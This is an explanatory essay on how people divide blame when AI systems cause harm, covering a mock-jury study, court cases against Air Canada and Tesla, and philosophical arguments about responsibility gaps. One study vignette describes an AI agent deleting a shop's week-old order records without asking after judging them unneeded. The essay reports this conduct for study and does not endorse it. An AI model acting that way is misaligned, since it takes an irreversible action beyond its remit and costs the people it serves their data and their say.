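If people give a machine some of the blame, someone else may have to bear that share, because a court cannot make the machine pay. In the mock-jury experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, 199 American adults each judged two of four invented accidents involving a generative AI system. A scammer used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping, a man with kidney disease followed a friend's weight-loss advice, an AI system leaked an unpublished novel, and another deleted a shop's records. The victim lost $100,000 each time.

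Participants first learned a simplified legal test of fault, which asks whether a party took less than reasonable care, whether the harm would have happened anyway, and whether anyone could have foreseen it. They then divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it, and the AI itself. Of the 190 people who passed the attention checks for both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one story. The AI received some fault in 97 of 389 judgments (25%), counting each person's judgment of each story separately.

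| Story | Records giving the AI some fault |
|---|---|
| Fake kidnapping | 15.6% |
| Weight-loss plan | 9.5% |
| Leaked manuscript | 39.6% |
| Deleted records | 37.1% |

In the story about deleted records, a restaurant owner asks an AI agent to fix his slow website and gives it the password to a server he shares with the shop. Because customers' food complaints have to be settled within two days, the agent assumes that orders more than a week old no longer matter and deletes them without asking. The story about the leaked novel describes no such reasoning, since the AI only memorised the text and reproduced it, but that AI was judged at fault about as often. In the other two stories, the company's product had not contributed to the harm. Judgements of fault therefore seem to have depended more on whether the product helped cause the harm than on any account of the AI's reasoning, though the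 stories differ in too many ways for a firm comparison.

One participant assigned 65% of the fault to the agent because it had deleted important data without checking with anyone. The participant assigned no separate blame to the agent's maker, so in this case, at least, blaming the machine replaced blaming the company.

The researchers then told everyone that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to redivide the fault among the other three parties. Three participants whose initial answers about the leaked manuscript were identical reacted quite differently.

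| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Participant A, afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Participant B, afterwards | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Participant C, afterwards | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the AI's fault goes to anyone other than the company that deployed it. The total leakage is

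leakage = the AI's original share − the increase in the company's share.

The leakage is 15 − 15 = 0 points for participant A and 15 − 7 = 8 points for B. For C, the company's share fell by 10, so the leakage is 15 − (−10) = 25 points, which is more than the AI's initial share.

Participant B may not have changed her mind about anyone. Without the AI, the three remaining shares add up to 85%. Dividing each by 0.85 gives 11.8%, 47.1% and 41.2%, which are B's answers after rounding. Against these rescaled shares, B shows no leakage, while C still shows about 17 points.

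Fault shifted to the victim, the user or both in 71 of 97 records (73%) by the simple measure and in 26 of 95 (27%) by the rescaled measure. The higher figure rests on the assumption that the company should take on all of the AI's share, so it includes people like B, who only kept their original proportions. The lower figure is better evidence that being unable to blame the AI made people harsher on the victim or the user, but it may still be a little high. No comparison group divided the fault twice with the AI still included, so some of the shift could be ordinary inconsistency, although participants could see their earlier answers.

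These shifts would cost a real victim money. If the law deducts the victim's own share from the $100,000, the three participants would award $90,000, $88,000 and $75,000. If the user also has no money and each defendant owes only its own share, the victim would collect $55,000, $47,000 or $30,000 from the company. Nguyen and colleagues propose letting victims recover the full award from any careless company or user ("joint and several liability"). This would protect a victim when the user cannot pay, but not when a juror like C moves fault onto the victim.

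The experiment gives little sign that jurors would then invent fault for rich companies. After learning rules under which a small change in fault could produce a large change in payment, participants crossed the relevant threshold in only 10 of 258 records, compared with 3 of 131 among people who learned simpler rules. Some who crossed it found a new argument about the facts and did not mention the money.

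The law also offers reasons to assign the machine's share to the company. American employers are generally liable for an employee's entire share of fault, and one could treat an AI agent the same way. In the European Union, strict liability applies to AI products released on or after 9 December 2026, so a victim won't have to prove that the maker was negligent.

People who attributed more agency to the AI systems they use every day assigned only slightly more fault to the AI in the stories (correlation ρ = 0.12), and the 95% confidence interval, −0.02 to 0.25, includes zero. Attributing feelings to those systems gave almost the same result. This is a weak test of whether attributed intentionality raises blame, because participants rated the chatbots they use rather than the systems they were judging. The steps of the Path Model predicted fault much better. When two human or corporate parties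 had each accidentally helped cause the harm, the one with more of a duty and ability to prevent it received at least as much fault as the other in 84% of pairs. Randomly shuffling the shares of fault would give 58%.

The study did not vary transparency. Every participant read the same version of a given story, and no AI in the stories explained itself. The results therefore show where blame of a machine may go, but not whether an explanation causes people to blame the machine.

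### An airline, a carmaker and a safety driver

Air Canada came close to blaming its own software in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's policy did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called the argument "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and ordered the airline to pay $812.02 in damages, interest and fees.

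The airline also tried to shift responsibility to Moffatt, arguing that he could have checked the correct policy through a link in the chatbot's answer. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. This is the kind of apparent control that worries Lima and colleagues, but here it did not make the customer responsible. The chatbot's answer was the central evidence only because it was wrong. The chatbot had not explained its reasoning, and the tribunal did not need an explanation to decide who should pay.

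In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury divided the fault between a driver and a manufacturer. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), summarises the case. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded about $43 million in compensation plus $200 million in punitive damages against it.

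In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked a federal appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce the total to about $172 million.

McGee was the nearest operator and had taken his eyes off the road, so the jury could easily have blamed only him. It did not, which suggests that moral crumple zones are not inevitable when people have months to examine the evidence. The reported facts include no explanation from the car. The dispute was between two parties who could pay damages, and what Autopilot might have "believed" had no obvious bearing on it.

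Public blame moved faster after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Elish describes television stations and websites repeating footage of the safety driver glancing down just before the impact. Within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's automatic braking was disabled while the software was driving. Releasing a readable account of what the software had detected along with the footage might have spread the early blame more evenly.

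But blaming the driver isn't always a mistake. In Texas, a Tesla hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. US investigators found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Elish's idea applies to operators with limited control, so it doesn't fit this driver, who had taken control.

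### Whether a machine can deserve blame

So far, blaming a machine has looked like a mistake mainly because it distracts from the people responsible. Many philosophers think it would be a mistake even without this distraction.

One reason blaming the system may be a mistake is that blame responds to ill will, or at least to a lack of proper regard for others. The delivery robot has no attitude towards the patient on ward 4, so a nurse who resents it is treating a fault as an insult. Someone could reply that ill will doesn't have to be a feeling, and that a system shows a kind of disregard if it represents patients' interests but gives them very little weight when it plans a route. But the hospital's robot follows a rule about door sensors and doesn't represent patients at all, so any disregard belongs to the people who wrote the rule. The reply has more force for a system that has learned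 its own priorities.

Another reason is that a blameworthy agent should be able to answer for what it did. Lima and colleagues cite the philosopher David Shoemaker, who holds that being answerable depends on being able to give the reasons for one's actions, and they observe that a system with explanations will seem to qualify. It actually qualifies only if the stated reasons produced the action. Answering for something also usually involves listening to objections and changing in response, which a displayed explanation cannot do.

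*Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, a philosophical essay in The Gradient, argues that future robots could meet this demand. A robot working among people would need to learn from their criticism, so engineers would have reason to build in what the essay calls "machine guilt", an internal state that represents an action as wrong, represents how wrong it was, and causes the robot to revise how it judges similar actions. This state need not feel like anything to the robot. The essay holds that an agent deserves blame when blaming it can serve the proper purposes of blame, which include judging an action wrong and getting the wrongdoer to acknowledge it. Blaming a robot that has machine guilt and reports what it has changed would serve both purposes, at least within the tasks the robot was built for.

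The argument is weakest where it moves from blame working to blame being deserved. People scold a dog to change its behaviour, without supposing that it deserves moral condemnation. One possible answer is that the robot, unlike a dog, can acknowledge having done wrong. But a language model can already write an apology, and few people would take that alone as proof that it deserved the blame. For the argument to hold, the acknowledgement must come from the state that corrects the robot's behaviour. A hospital could in principle check this by testing whether the robot stops treating silent sensors as locked doors, and whether the criticism caused the change.

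The philosopher Robert Sparrow raises another objection in a 2007 paper on autonomous weapons. He argues that holding someone morally responsible implies that punishing them could make sense, that punishment involves suffering, and that machines cannot suffer. He adds that if engineers built a weapon that could suffer in a morally compelling way, sending it to war would defeat the purpose of sparing soldiers.

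The Gradient replies that people could condemn a robot by disabling or destroying it, which would serve the useful purposes of punishment without causing pain. It argues that if human punishment has to hurt only because pain teaches people guilt, a robot that learns without pain lacks nothing important. If people want wrongdoers to hurt because they enjoy it, that desire deserves no respect. This argument omits retributivism, the view Sparrow relies on, which holds that wrongdoers deserve to suffer whether or not the suffering teaches them anything or pleases anyone. Retributivists would not accept disabling a painless machine as a substitute.

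People hold corporations responsible even though corporations feel nothing. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2023) mentions the philosopher Christian List's proposal that AI systems could qualify as responsible agents in a similar way. The comparison answers the objection that only feeling creatures can be responsible. It is less helpful on sanctions, because a company has money to lose and managers who can explain themselves, and a delivery robot has neither. Making the robot itself legally responsible might just shield the company that made it.

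Even if a machine deserved blame, that would not reduce the blame its makers deserve. A careless employee and the employer who failed to train her can both be fully at fault. So an argument that some systems are blameworthy supports blaming the system as well as the people, but not blaming it instead of them.

### When nobody seems to deserve it

Blaming the system instead of a person would matter less if no person were to blame. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He argues that the aircraft is not a moral agent, but that its programmers and commander did not control its choice, so holding them responsible would be like holding parents responsible for what their grown children do. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody can justly be held responsible. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use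 such weapons.

In 2016, John Danaher, another philosopher, added the psychological claim that people want to blame and punish someone when an agent causes harm. If no one deserves blame or punishment, the result is a "retribution gap". Danaher fears that people will then find scapegoats, or that manufacturers will encourage them to blame the robots. He also thinks people may lose trust in the law if they keep seeing harm go unpunished.

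The hospital's rule-based route program leaves hardly any gap, because engineers chose the rule that failed. The program trained on a year of deliveries comes closer to leaving one, since nobody chose the calculation that picked ward 6. But someone decided to let it carry antibiotics without a second check. If that decision was reasonable, it may not be unjust that nobody is to blame. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare such cases to a bridge that engineers properly built to survive a 500-year storm. If a 1,000-year storm destroys it, nobody is to blame. The Gradient objects that the comparison fails for machines that make moral choices of their own, since nobody would excuse a soldier's war crime because soldiers in general had become safer. That objection hardly applies to a delivery robot.

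The Gradient also doubts that people's wish to blame would go unsatisfied. It cites an experiment in which a robot called Robovie wrongly insisted that players had found only five items in a game and so had not won. Afterwards, 65% of the players held the robot accountable to some degree, while none said the same of a vending machine. If people are content to blame robots, they don't need another scapegoat. Kneer and Christen see this willingness as a danger, because people satisfied with blaming the robot may stop looking for a human who deserves the blame.

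One study tested Danaher's claim with a version of Sparrow's story. After exclusions, 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany read about a combat aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers. Some read that the pilot was an experienced human, and others that it was an AI system able to make its own decisions. Everyone rated the wrongness of the bombing and the moral responsibility of the pilot and of the general who sent the aircraft.

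| Rating | With the AI pilot, compared with the human pilot | Size of difference (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongness of the bombing | No clear difference | 0.14 |
| Responsibility of the pilot | Lower | 0.89 |
| Responsibility of the general | Higher | 0.65 |
| Average of pilot and general | No clear difference | 0.16 |

People held the AI less responsible than the human pilot, but on average still rated its moral responsibility above the midpoint of the seven-point scale. The pattern was similar in all three countries, except that in Japan the AI's rating did not differ clearly from the midpoint. Participants answered a separate question about who had caused the deaths, so the ratings of moral responsibility are less likely to reflect causation alone.

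The results support Danaher's view that people look for someone to hold responsible. They are weaker evidence about retribution, because participants answered no questions about punishment. Kneer and Christen also note that the evidence for a natural human desire for retribution is mixed.

Kneer and Christen also conclude that people partly excuse humans who work with autonomous systems. In their main comparison, however, participants held the general more responsible when he sent an AI than when he sent a human. They held him less responsible than a human pilot who dropped the bomb himself, but that compares giving an order with carrying out a crime. In this story, at least, blaming the machine did not excuse the general. Part of the responsibility that a human pilot would have carried seems to have shifted to him as the person who chose to use the machine.
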